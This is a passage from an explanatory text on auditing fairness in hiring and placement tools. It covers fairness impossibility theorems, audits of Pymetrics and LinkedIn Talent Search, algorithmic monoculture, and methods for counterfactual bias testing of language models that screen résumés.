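Chouldechova derived this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides could be right because the base rates differed. In data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. Chouldechova proved that if the base rates differ and the PPV is the same in both groups, the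 false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups. (The false negative rate is 1 minus the TPR.) Models that make no false positives are an exception, because the PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% have the good outcome.
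- Balance for the positive class: people with the good outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people without it have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of people with the good outcome and $y$ the average score of those without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

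$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x).$$

Balance requires the same $x$ and $y$ in both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, the equation holds for both only when prediction is perfect ($x = 1$ and $y = 0$).

Other pairs of measures also conflict when base rates differ, some less severely. According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the true and false positive rates are equal, but such a model is useless because it selects good and bad candidates at the same rate. Demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold if the true positive rate is higher in the group with the lower base rate. For the business students, the women's true positive rate would have to be 1.14 times the men's (for example, 91% and 80%), which an employer might accept.

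### Whether the conflict matters in practice

The theorems are about exact equality, which no employer needs. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied how much easier it is to meet several fairness measures at once if the rates may differ slightly between groups. They rounded every rate to a whole percentage point and counted the mathematically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV. Allowing differences of up to 10 points raised the number of combinations from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were still many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

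Placement rates for men and women in the placement file differ by only 9 points, and it is easy to find a combination of TPR, false positive rate and PPV in which each differs between the sexes by 5 points or less. For example, if the TPR is 90% for both sexes and the false positive rate is 35% for men and 30% for women, the PPV is 86.8% for men and 83.7% for women.

This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. In that version, the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. Bell and colleagues show that a tolerance of 5 points is still far from that limit.

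Even when a combination of rates is mathematically possible, a model may not be able to achieve it. Bell and colleagues also searched real datasets for lists of people that met all three conditions. The search sometimes failed even though it used everyone's true outcome, which no employer knows in advance. In results from a Ukrainian language exam, the outcome applied to 4% of girls and 11% of boys, and the search found no suitable list of any size, although the gap was only 6 points. The search failed because, in the formula, the false positive rate depends on the odds, $p/(1-p)$, and the boys' odds were 2.7 times the girls'. In the placement file, the men's odds are 1.5 times the women's. The conditions are therefore likely to conflict more for an employer that hires 2% of one group and 5% of another than for a college that places most of its students.

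*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a trained model's predictions to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity as closely as possible at the same time. The method improved fairness on these measures together with little loss of performance. A college should therefore check how much the measures conflict in its own data before it gives up on any of them.

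A better label could also ease the conflict. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites work arguing that the impossibility results often depend on hidden assumptions about how the data arose. In the earlier example of label bias, men and women were equally capable, but men got more offers. A model that predicts offers therefore faces the conflict unless it is perfect. The base rates for ability are the same, so a model that predicts ability could pass every measure without contradicting the theorems, though it might still fail some by predicting better for men.

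Equalizing base rates in the data is a poor substitute for measuring the right outcome. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalize the groups' base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked the model against data from audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications.

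### Intersecting groups

A tool can pass for women and for disadvantaged castes but fail for women from disadvantaged castes. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| Selected out of 100 | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged castes | 60 | 55 | 57.5% |
| Disadvantaged castes | 55 | 40 | 47.5% |
| All castes | 57.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The impact ratio is 0.83 for both women and disadvantaged castes, so both pass the guideline. For women from disadvantaged castes it is $40/60 = 0.67$, because the guideline now compares them with men from advantaged castes. Auditing gender and caste separately would miss this disparity.

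The overall rate for women is an average of the rates for the two groups of women, so it must lie between them. The same is true of base rates. Bell and colleagues use this to show that the largest gap in base rates between intersecting groups is never smaller than the gap between the broader groups, and is usually larger. Measuring fairness across intersecting groups therefore also makes it harder to satisfy several measures together.

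With more than two groups, the auditor has to choose what to compare each one with. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021) compares each group of students with everyone else. In the table above, the rate for women from disadvantaged castes is 40%, and the rate for everyone else is 56.7%. That gap of 16.7 points is smaller than the 20-point gap with the top group. Comparing a group with everyone else hides some of its disadvantage, because other disadvantaged groups pull the average down. But comparing it with the top group exaggerates gaps when groups are small, because the highest of many uncertain rates is probably partly due to luck.

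Small groups are the main practical obstacle. If a quarter of the 76 women in the placement file came from disadvantaged castes, that group would have only 19 people, far too few for a test. In any case, the file has no column for caste, disability or age. A college could combine several years of records if its recruitment hadn't changed much over that time. If the groups are still small, it should publish the counts and a confidence interval, and read the rejected applications for problems it can't detect statistically.

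### Missing demographic data

Employers often don't know which protected groups applicants belong to. In the Pymetrics data, race is missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%, partly because each employer decides whether Pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so their results on Black applicants cover 772 of the 1,746 positions.

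Leaving out people with missing data is safe only if the gap in selection rates between groups is the same among them as among the rest. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and 200 of each report their gender. If the tool selects half of the reporting applicants of each gender, the audit finds a ratio of women's to men's selection rates of 1.0. If it selects 40% of the other women and 60% of the other men, the true ratio is $220/280 = 0.79$, which fails the four-fifths rule. Comparing people who did and didn't report their gender would not reveal the problem, because the tool selects 50% of both groups.

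Some auditors guess people's protected group from their names. Wrong guesses usually make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the guesses are wrong for a random 10% of each, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. The method would fail to identify caste for most students at the elite college that Shukla studied, because their names don't clearly indicate it. It is better to ask people directly, explain the purpose clearly, and keep their answers from anyone who selects candidates.

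Missing inputs can also affect the results. Anahideh and colleagues predicted degree completion from an American survey in which up to a third of students left a given question unanswered. They found that filling the gaps with estimates introduced bias when the students in the test resembled those in past data. An auditor should therefore calculate the measures with and without the filled-in values, and report how many people in each group had missing entries.

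## Auditing a screening tool that is in use

What an auditor can find out depends mainly on their access to the tool. A college that builds its own placement model has the predictions, data and code, so it can calculate any of these measures. An employer that buys a screening tool usually sees only scores or recommendations, and an outsider sees even less.

| Type of audit | What the auditor sees | What it can establish | What it misses |
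|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the vendor's code | Source code and some training data | Whether the vendor's fairness checks work as described | What happens to real applicants |
| Analysis of real decisions | Recommendations for past applicants | Selection rates for each group in each job | Why the rates differ |
| Outside test of a live service | Whatever a paying customer sees | Whether results match the vendor's public claims | People's actual gender and race, and any results the service hides |

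Researchers have audited both the code and the decisions of Pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests, and came to very different conclusions.

### An audit of Pymetrics' code

Applicants to a Pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short computer games. One, about popping balloons, measures willingness to take risks, and others measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning. For each job, the client asks at least 50 current employees in that role to play the games, and Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish them from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend". Some of the random people might have done the job well, so a high score means only that an applicant plays like the current employees.

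Pymetrics says it tests every model for adverse impact before a client uses it. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* describes how Wilson, Mislove and colleagues checked this claim in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics funded the work through a grant to their employer, Northeastern University, and paid in full before it saw the results. The researchers kept the right to publish unfavorable findings. They later co-wrote a peer-reviewed paper about the audit with Pymetrics staff, which makes them look less independent.

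The researchers received the program that Pymetrics staff fill in to build a model, along with seven copies completed for real clients, only one of which included its data. The code calculated the impact ratio correctly for both genders and five racial and ethnic groups, and the models did not use gender or race as inputs. The researchers also fed the program deliberately biased data but could not get an unfair model past its fairness check. They concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit.

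The audit is good evidence that the check existed and worked as described, but weaker evidence about how the models treat actual applicants. Pymetrics tested each model on a "bias set", a random sample of past players who had stated their gender and race. People applying for a particular job may play differently. The program also used the impact ratio to guide its search for an acceptable model, and a model chosen because it does well on one sample will usually do somewhat worse on the next.

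Wilson and colleagues agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine the models that Pymetrics customizes for particular clients, or whether the company's games predict job performance. They also left out the company's annual retest of models already in use, which would have been the closest thing to testing the models on real applicants.

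### Testing each position separately

Bommasani and colleagues obtained Pymetrics' recommendations under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the findings. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics' own researchers had also pooled the results and found no problem.

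US guidelines apply the rule to each job, however, and pooling can hide disparities. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Job B | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both jobs fail the rule, and each gap is very unlikely to be due to chance ($z = 3.1$). The pooled figures show no gap, even though women who applied for job A were at a disadvantage.

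Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. For example, an employer might select 80% of both the 150 men and the 50 women who apply for one job, and 40% of both the 50 men and the 150 women who apply for another. The selection rates are equal within each job, but the pooled rates are 70% for men and 50% for women, a ratio of 0.71.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested the Pymetrics positions one by one, they found adverse impact mainly against Black and Asian applicants:

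| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group's rate there had matched the highest | 11,513 | 29,320 |

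With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, no more than about 5% of the flagged positions, or about four of the 82, should be false alarms on average. The researchers point out that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much legally, because an agency can choose to investigate a single employer.

The 25.9% is a share of applications from Black applicants, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives it as a share of the applicants themselves. The missing 11,513 recommendations are about 7% of all applications from Black applicants, so the 25.9% doesn't mean that a quarter of those applications failed because of bias. Within the 82 positions, though, the missing recommendations amount to an average gap of 29 percentage points from the most selected group, which is very large even if picking out the positions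 with the worst results exaggerates it somewhat.

Pooling results across positions probably hid adverse impact against Black applicants mostly by dilution, since about three quarters of their applications went to positions without it. Stanford HAI explains the masking with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, but the data suggest that such offsetting played a smaller part. White applicants faced adverse impact in only 4 of 877 positions, so jobs with the opposite disparity were rare.

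The paper's appendix reports much less adverse impact by gender than by race. After correction, 17 positions (1.75%) showed adverse impact against women and one showed it against men. Those 17 positions received less than 1% of women's applications. An auditor who checked only gender would have approved nearly every model. But 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their combined race and gender group. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants, partly because each group is now compared with the most selected combination of race and gender, which is a higher standard.

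Nobody knows why the disparities arose. The models had no names, résumés or demographic data. In Smith's interview *Q&A* (2026), the economist Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, she says, risk aversion looks different in someone living in poverty than in someone who has never missed a meal. She adds that the models learn from each firm's current staff, who are probably not very diverse. The study contains no causal evidence for either explanation.

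For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This comparison doesn't show that Pymetrics is worse than ordinary hiring, because the fictional applicants were equally good by design, whereas real applicants may differ in whatever the games measure.

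The results have other limits. Because most applicants' race is missing, the true shares could be higher or lower than those in the table. The records contain recommendations but no hiring decisions or evidence of who would have done the job well, so they can't show whether any employer broke the law. At least 6.6% of the applicants lived in India, but the race question used American categories, which don't record caste. The data end in 2022, the year Pymetrics changed hands, and today's models may behave differently. Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, as Lichtenberg reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

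Employers have reason to test by position even if Pymetrics has improved, because vendors still advertise results for a model as a whole. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports that the company's matching model passed an audit under New York's law. The official guidance for that law appears to call for pooling data from different employers. An employer should ask any vendor for the results in its own positions, or calculate them from its own records.

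Calculating fairness measures requires records of each decision. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that the agency could not see the logic or weights of the platform it used and had no record of the keywords its staff had used to search for candidates. The auditors could still compare men's and women's shortlisting rates for each year from 2017 to 2022, which shows whether a gap is stable or growing. But they couldn't follow anyone past the shortlist, because employers had not reported whom they hired.

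### Rejection by every employer

In an algorithmic monoculture, many employers rely on the same or similar screening algorithms. By May 2023, more than 60% of the 100 largest American companies used one vendor, HireVue. The worry is that an applicant who fails one employer's screening will fail everywhere else.

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 Pymetrics models that more than one employer used. An applicant to two employers that share a model gets exactly the same score at both, but few people applied to two such employers. More often, different models scored applicants using the same game results, because Pymetrics stores the results and reuses them for up to 330 days.

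To measure the effect, the researchers compared the share of people who got no recommendation anywhere with the share they would expect if each position decided independently. If positions 1 to $k$ recommend shares $s_1, \dots, s_k$ of their applicants, the independent rate is

$$P(\text{no recommendation}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k).$$

The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had that rate and rejections were independent, $0.418^4$, or 3%, of people with four applications would be rejected from all four, and about 0.02% of people with ten would be rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The researchers' baseline uses each position's own rejection rate, so it differs slightly from this estimate, but the actual share of people rejected everywhere was above it for any number of applications. The 10% is more reliable than the 4% because it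 represents roughly 3,600 of 35,712 people, while the 4% represents about 21 of the 522 who applied to exactly ten positions.

This clearly rules out independence, but there is little reason to expect independence, because some applicants are better than others and employers with nothing in common will often agree about them. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and pass any screening with a probability of 80%, while the other half pass with a probability of 20%. If four employers judge separately, about 21% of applicants will be rejected by all four. The formula predicts 6% because it uses only each employer's overall pass rate of 50%.

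Bommasani and colleagues answer that the independent rate fits Kline's experiment well. Among fictional applicants with four applications, 29% heard from nobody, compared with a predicted 33%. However, Kline's team had made the résumés equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for employers to agree about. The match therefore doesn't show that real applicants would get independent decisions without a shared vendor. Bommasani's team acknowledges having no measure of applicants' quality. Some of the excess probably comes from the shared games and some from real differences between people, but the data can't separate the two.

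To find out how many applications an unlucky person would need, the researchers also had Pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom got results. Even the least successful of these 939 got recommendations from 52 models, or 11%.

Since nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced. This left an average of 145 plausible models per person. When they drew from these at random, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. With 939 people, 0.1% is about one person, so the figure of 25 depends on the few applicants whom the models recommended least often. Someone recommended by only 11% of models would still have roughly a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 models chosen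 at random. A recommendation also only sends the applicant on to a human recruiter.

A placement office could look for the same pattern, because it knows which companies rejected each student. If students with similar marks, subjects and experience do much worse when the companies they apply to share a vendor, the office has a reason to question the vendor. The file of 215 business students can't support this check because it records one result per student and names no companies.

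### Whether shared algorithms are unfair

The best-known complaint about monoculture is that it shuts some people out of work altogether. Kathleen Creel, who worked on the Pymetrics study, has developed this complaint in several papers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) set out her argument and reject it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Creel draws on contractualism, the view that a rule is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject a shared algorithm if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people in that position. She suggests that each employer add some randomness to its screening.

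Hedden and Raghavan reply that when employers share an algorithm, it changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. If ten employers with one post each rank 100 applicants identically, the first hires the top applicant, the second hires the next, and ten people find work. Ten different rankings would also lead to ten hires. But Creel's argument is about reaching a human recruiter, and more people would do that if employers used different algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that reaching a recruiter is worth much to someone who still doesn't get the job, though they grant that an interview can give practice and confidence.

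The reply about numbers seems right, but it leaves open whether monoculture harms some groups more than others. Variety seems safer in one respect, because a single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than ninety algorithms all are. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that a person can fail without coming last on any list. If ninety employers each have one post, someone who comes second on every list may still be out of work. They conclude that sharing one algorithm is worse if every available algorithm is strongly biased against some group, and that variety can be worse if none is. The Pymetrics disparities fell mostly on the same two racial groups, but they come from one vendor, so they can't show whether a mixture of vendors would do better.

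Another version of the complaint is that a fixed ranking gives some applicants no chance at all. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have claims to something scarce, each person's chance of getting it should be proportional to the strength of their claim. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this when some applicants are better qualified. Even if it does, a fixed ranking may come closer to the ideal than a random one. If two people deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

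Long-term exclusion is a more serious concern, because long unemployment does lasting harm. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and experience, and that varied rankings don't guarantee that different people will be excluded over time. If two employers rank three people in opposite orders and each hires its first choice, neither hires the person in the middle. The same person is left out again if both employers reverse their rankings the next year.

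The first part of this answer doesn't fit Pymetrics well. An applicant who does poorly in the games can't replay them for up to 330 days, even if they learn more in the meantime, and every client's model uses the same results. Hedden and Raghavan consider it a caricature of monoculture to assume that people can't improve their scores, but Pymetrics comes close to that for almost a year. Letting people replay the games sooner would solve much of the problem without changing vendors.

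Hedden and Raghavan think the most convincing objection to employers all using the same algorithm is about accuracy. Separate algorithms make different mistakes, so a good applicant whom one employer overlooks may get a job at another. When everyone uses the same algorithm, its mistakes go uncorrected, and employers never try the kinds of applicant it screens out. Employers therefore have a reason of their own to avoid the vendor that all their competitors use. A single tool that averaged many different algorithms could keep most of the benefit of variety, but it's unclear whether anyone could build one in practice.

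### An outside test of LinkedIn

Recruiters use LinkedIn Talent Search to look for candidates who may not have applied for a job. They enter skills or job titles and get a ranked list, 25 people to a page. The software first collects the members who match the search, then scores them on how qualified they seem and how likely they are to reply.

LinkedIn has said that it also balances the ranking by gender, using a method described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019). If 40% of the matching candidates are women, women should fill about 40% of the top places, however many places are counted, so the first 25 should include ten women. The company measured success by skew, the natural logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the top places and its share of all matching candidates. Eight women instead of ten gives $\ln(0.8)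 = -0.22$. In a live test on the top 100 places, balancing improved the average skew of the worse-off gender from −0.259 to −0.011, or from 77% of its expected share to 99%.

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues tested LinkedIn's candidate search from outside the company, without its permission. They used Recruiter Lite, a limited version of LinkedIn Recruiter that costs $170 a month, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches made in New York between December 2024 and May 2025. Forty searches were for job titles such as "civil engineer", and the other 38 combined skills and titles from real job advertisements. They repeated many of the searches over five days.

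LinkedIn doesn't show recruiters a candidate's gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names, using American birth records and commercial name databases. When two of them labelled 5,700 profiles by hand from names and photographs, they agreed with the automatic labels 95% of the time.

Women were underrepresented at the top of nearly every list for a specific job, but the gap had almost disappeared by the third or fourth page. The table shows how far each gender's average share of the first 25 places fell below its expected share, in percentage points.

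| Ranking | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by job title | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Searches for specific jobs | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| All searches, in random order | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Both genders fell short even in random order, probably because profiles the researchers couldn't see took up some of the places. Compared with random order, women lost just under 2 percentage points, or about half a place on a page of 25. That is a small disadvantage in one search, but recruiters run many searches and may not read beyond the first page.

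The researchers also checked LinkedIn's own figure for the average skew of the worse-off gender, which was −0.011. They estimated it at −0.21 for the top 100 places and −0.36 for the top 25. This measure takes whichever gender did worse in each search, so it is negative even when the order is random, and it overstates what women lose. The difference is still good evidence that the lists on Recruiter Lite are not as closely balanced as LinkedIn described in 2019.

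That doesn't prove that LinkedIn has stopped balancing them. Recruiter Lite hides people outside the recruiter's extended network, so a list could be balanced as a whole but look unbalanced to the customer. Errors in the inferred genders would have a similar effect. Behzad and colleagues think LinkedIn probably still does some balancing, since the gap shrinks further down the list. But the gap would shrink with or without balancing, because a group's share of a complete list always equals its share of the candidates.

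Women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 places over the following days. This difference disappeared by the 75th place. The researchers couldn't tell whether people dropped out because someone had hired them or because the software had reordered the list.

The results for race showed no consistent pattern. White candidates were underrepresented in some sets of searches and overrepresented in others, and they dropped out at about the same rate as other candidates. This offers little reassurance, because many of the race labels were probably wrong. Software that guessed race from names agreed with human judges only 65.5% of the time across four categories, so the researchers reduced these to "White" and "other", which raised agreement to 72%. If 28% of the labels are wrong at random in two groups of equal size, a true gap of 10 percentage points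 would be measured as 4.4. LinkedIn would struggle to do better with recorded data, since only about 6% of its American members have stated their race.

A counterfactual test would avoid guessing, because the researchers would write the profiles themselves and change only the name. They tried to create such profiles, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them. They have asked LinkedIn to allow test accounts that auditors can search for but real recruiters never see.

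## Testing language models that read résumés

LinkedIn's spam detection interfered with a counterfactual test, but such a test is easy to run on a language model. An auditor can send the model as many invented résumés as the budget allows, change only the name between copies, and compare the answers. Passing this test is a weaker condition than counterfactual fairness.

### Running the test

The auditor needs the employer's real prompt, some of its job advertisements and a set of résumés like those it receives. The procedure is then:

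1. Make copies of each résumé that differ only in the name, or in one other sign of the group, such as a pronoun. Use many names for each group.
2. Send every copy to the model with the same job, prompt and settings.
3. Send some copies twice without changing anything, to see how often the answer changes by itself.
4. Repeat this for other jobs and with slightly different prompts. If the model compares applicants, swap their order too.
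5. Compare the copies of each résumé with each other.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a chain of language models that writes the test résumés. It writes neutral résumés, then variants that add one signal of group membership and leave the qualifications unchanged. An auditor should still read a sample, in case the variants differ in other ways.

Suppose a placement office tests a model on 100 résumés, each with a woman's name and with a man's:

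| | Man's version: interview | Man's version: no interview |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's version: interview** | 52 | 12 |
| **Woman's version: no interview** | 4 | 32 |

The model selects 64 of the women and 56 of the men. Only the 16 résumés with different answers tell the auditor anything about the direction of the gap. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of disagreement, here $b = 12$ and $c = 4$:

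$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(8-1)^2}{16} = 3.06$$

The p-value is 0.08. It would have been 0.25 with 100 women and 100 different men, so matching makes the test more sensitive. With 400 résumés and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.0001.

Résumé pairs for the same job are not independent, because a model may react to names in some jobs and not in others. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, made four pairs for each of 6,006 American job postings and resampled whole postings to calculate confidence intervals.

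The third step matters because a model's answers can vary even when its input stays the same. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable word, but Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, point out that current systems are not strictly predictable even at that setting. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés and ran every combination of name, résumé and job twice. The wording differed slightly more between names than between two runs with the same name, so the names had some effect, mainly on the sentence that judged the applicant's fit for the job. When a model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, that sentence made the decisions less stable without consistently hurting any group.

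Many decisions can therefore change even when the average gap is near zero. In the race test by Gao and colleagues, the model GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two names in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs (12%), almost equally often in each direction. It recommended only 13% of the candidates, so nearly half of its recommendations went to a résumé that it rejected under the other name. The researchers treated the model's answer to each résumé as fixed, so it's unclear how many of these differences were due to the names rather than chance. In the gender test, which used the same prompt, the model recommended 45% of candidates, so something else may have changed between the two tests.

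Repeated queries cost money. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use fewer by choosing those that should most reduce the uncertainty in the estimate. When GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's professions from biographies, their method estimated the difference in accuracy between groups to within 0.02 after about 340 queries, compared with 1,748 using ordinary sampling. They have not tested it on hiring decisions.

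### What a name conveys

A name can suggest class, age and religion as well as gender or race. An old-fashioned first name suggests an older applicant. In India, a name may reveal religion, region and caste at once. If a model scores an applicant with a Muslim name lower than one with a Hindu name, the gap may come from the religion, region or class the name suggests.

Models may also favour particular names. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) invented 30 people with common names chosen to suggest white Americans. Claude 3 Haiku still picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons. That result alone could be luck, since 30 names make 435 pairs, but Claude 3 Haiku's choices were also spread much less evenly across names than GPT-4o-mini's. An auditor who uses one man's name and one woman's name could easily mistake such a preference for gender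 bias.

Measured bias can depend on how a prompt signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and direction of the bias depended on the signal used. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) compared typical men's and women's names with neutral names followed by pronouns such as "(she/her)". For two of the models they tested, the gap in recommended pay was about twice as large with the pronouns.

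A college named on a résumé can signal an applicant's race, as a name can. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralized the models' internal signal for race, which they had located using other data, so race was probably part of the reason, though the colleges may also differ in prestige.

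Tests that use matched résumés can't reveal every kind of bias. If both versions contain the same career gap, the test can't detect a penalty for career gaps, although that penalty would fall mostly on women. An employer still has to compare selection rates between groups of its real applicants.

### Scoring one résumé or choosing between two

Suppose a model scores the same résumé 80.2 with a woman's name and 80.0 with a man's. The difference has no effect if everyone above 75 gets an interview, but if the model has to choose one of the two, it may pick the woman every time. Showing the model both names together may also make gender more prominent in the decision.

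GPT-4o-mini favoured women in both kinds of test, but by very different amounts. In the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, it recommended women 1.85 percentage points more often than men. When Yin and colleagues had it choose between a man and a woman, it picked the woman 54.8% of the time, 9.6 points more often than the man. The two studies used different résumés, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why percentages from the two kinds of test shouldn't be put on the same scale.

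In the study by Yin and colleagues, the order of the résumés mattered far more than gender. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the first of two very good résumés and the second of two weaker ones. The candidate in the favoured position won 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. That figure overstates the effect for typical applicants, because the researchers chose résumés so similar that their order could change the choice. Even so, an auditor should always present each pair in both orders, because otherwise a model that usually picks the first résumé will seem to favour whichever group the auditor puts first.

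At temperature zero, comparing two résumés in both orders may still not reveal which one a model favors. A model that slightly favors résumé A but strongly favors whichever résumé comes first will pick A in one order and B in the other, so it appears to favor neither. Yin and colleagues recommend raising the temperature and repeating the comparison many times, so that a slight preference for A shows up as more picks for A than for B.

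### Results from 2024 to 2026

In the best-known early study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) had three language models rank résumés. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These percentages measure how often the models favoured a group, not how strongly. The study used retrieval, which converts résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and ranks the résumés by how closely they match the job. Most later studies instead asked chat models for a score or a decision.

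An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT and found differences of 1–2 percentage points in the chance of being hired. They then had five chat models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills. Their own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores than men and that most gave Black men lower scores than White men. These are the results for GPT-3.5, on a scale of 0 to 100:

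| Group | Score compared with White men | Chance of passing a cut-off of 80, compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

Testing for race alone would have missed nearly all of this. Together, the two Black groups average only 0.07 points below the two White groups, because Black women's advantage offsets Black men's disadvantage.

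Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps, this time in favour of Black applicants and women. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and warned against discrimination in every prompt. With a short, generic prompt, the gaps were below 2 percentage points. When they added Meta's name and location and text from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6–9 points, and Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, favoured them by 11. The gender gaps were generally smaller.

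When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the detail that indicated the applicant's group reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, so reading them cannot replace the paired test.

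Gerszberg and colleagues asked older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, three separate questions about 120 real résumés: how qualified the person was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Overall, the models recommended hiring women about 14% more often than men with identical résumés, but mostly recommended lower pay for them. The researchers highlight a case in which women would earn 89 cents for every dollar paid to men, but this comes from one model, one industry and one prompt. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. Their formula for bias is less useful than these figures because it uses p-values, which depend on the number of queries as well as the size of the gap.

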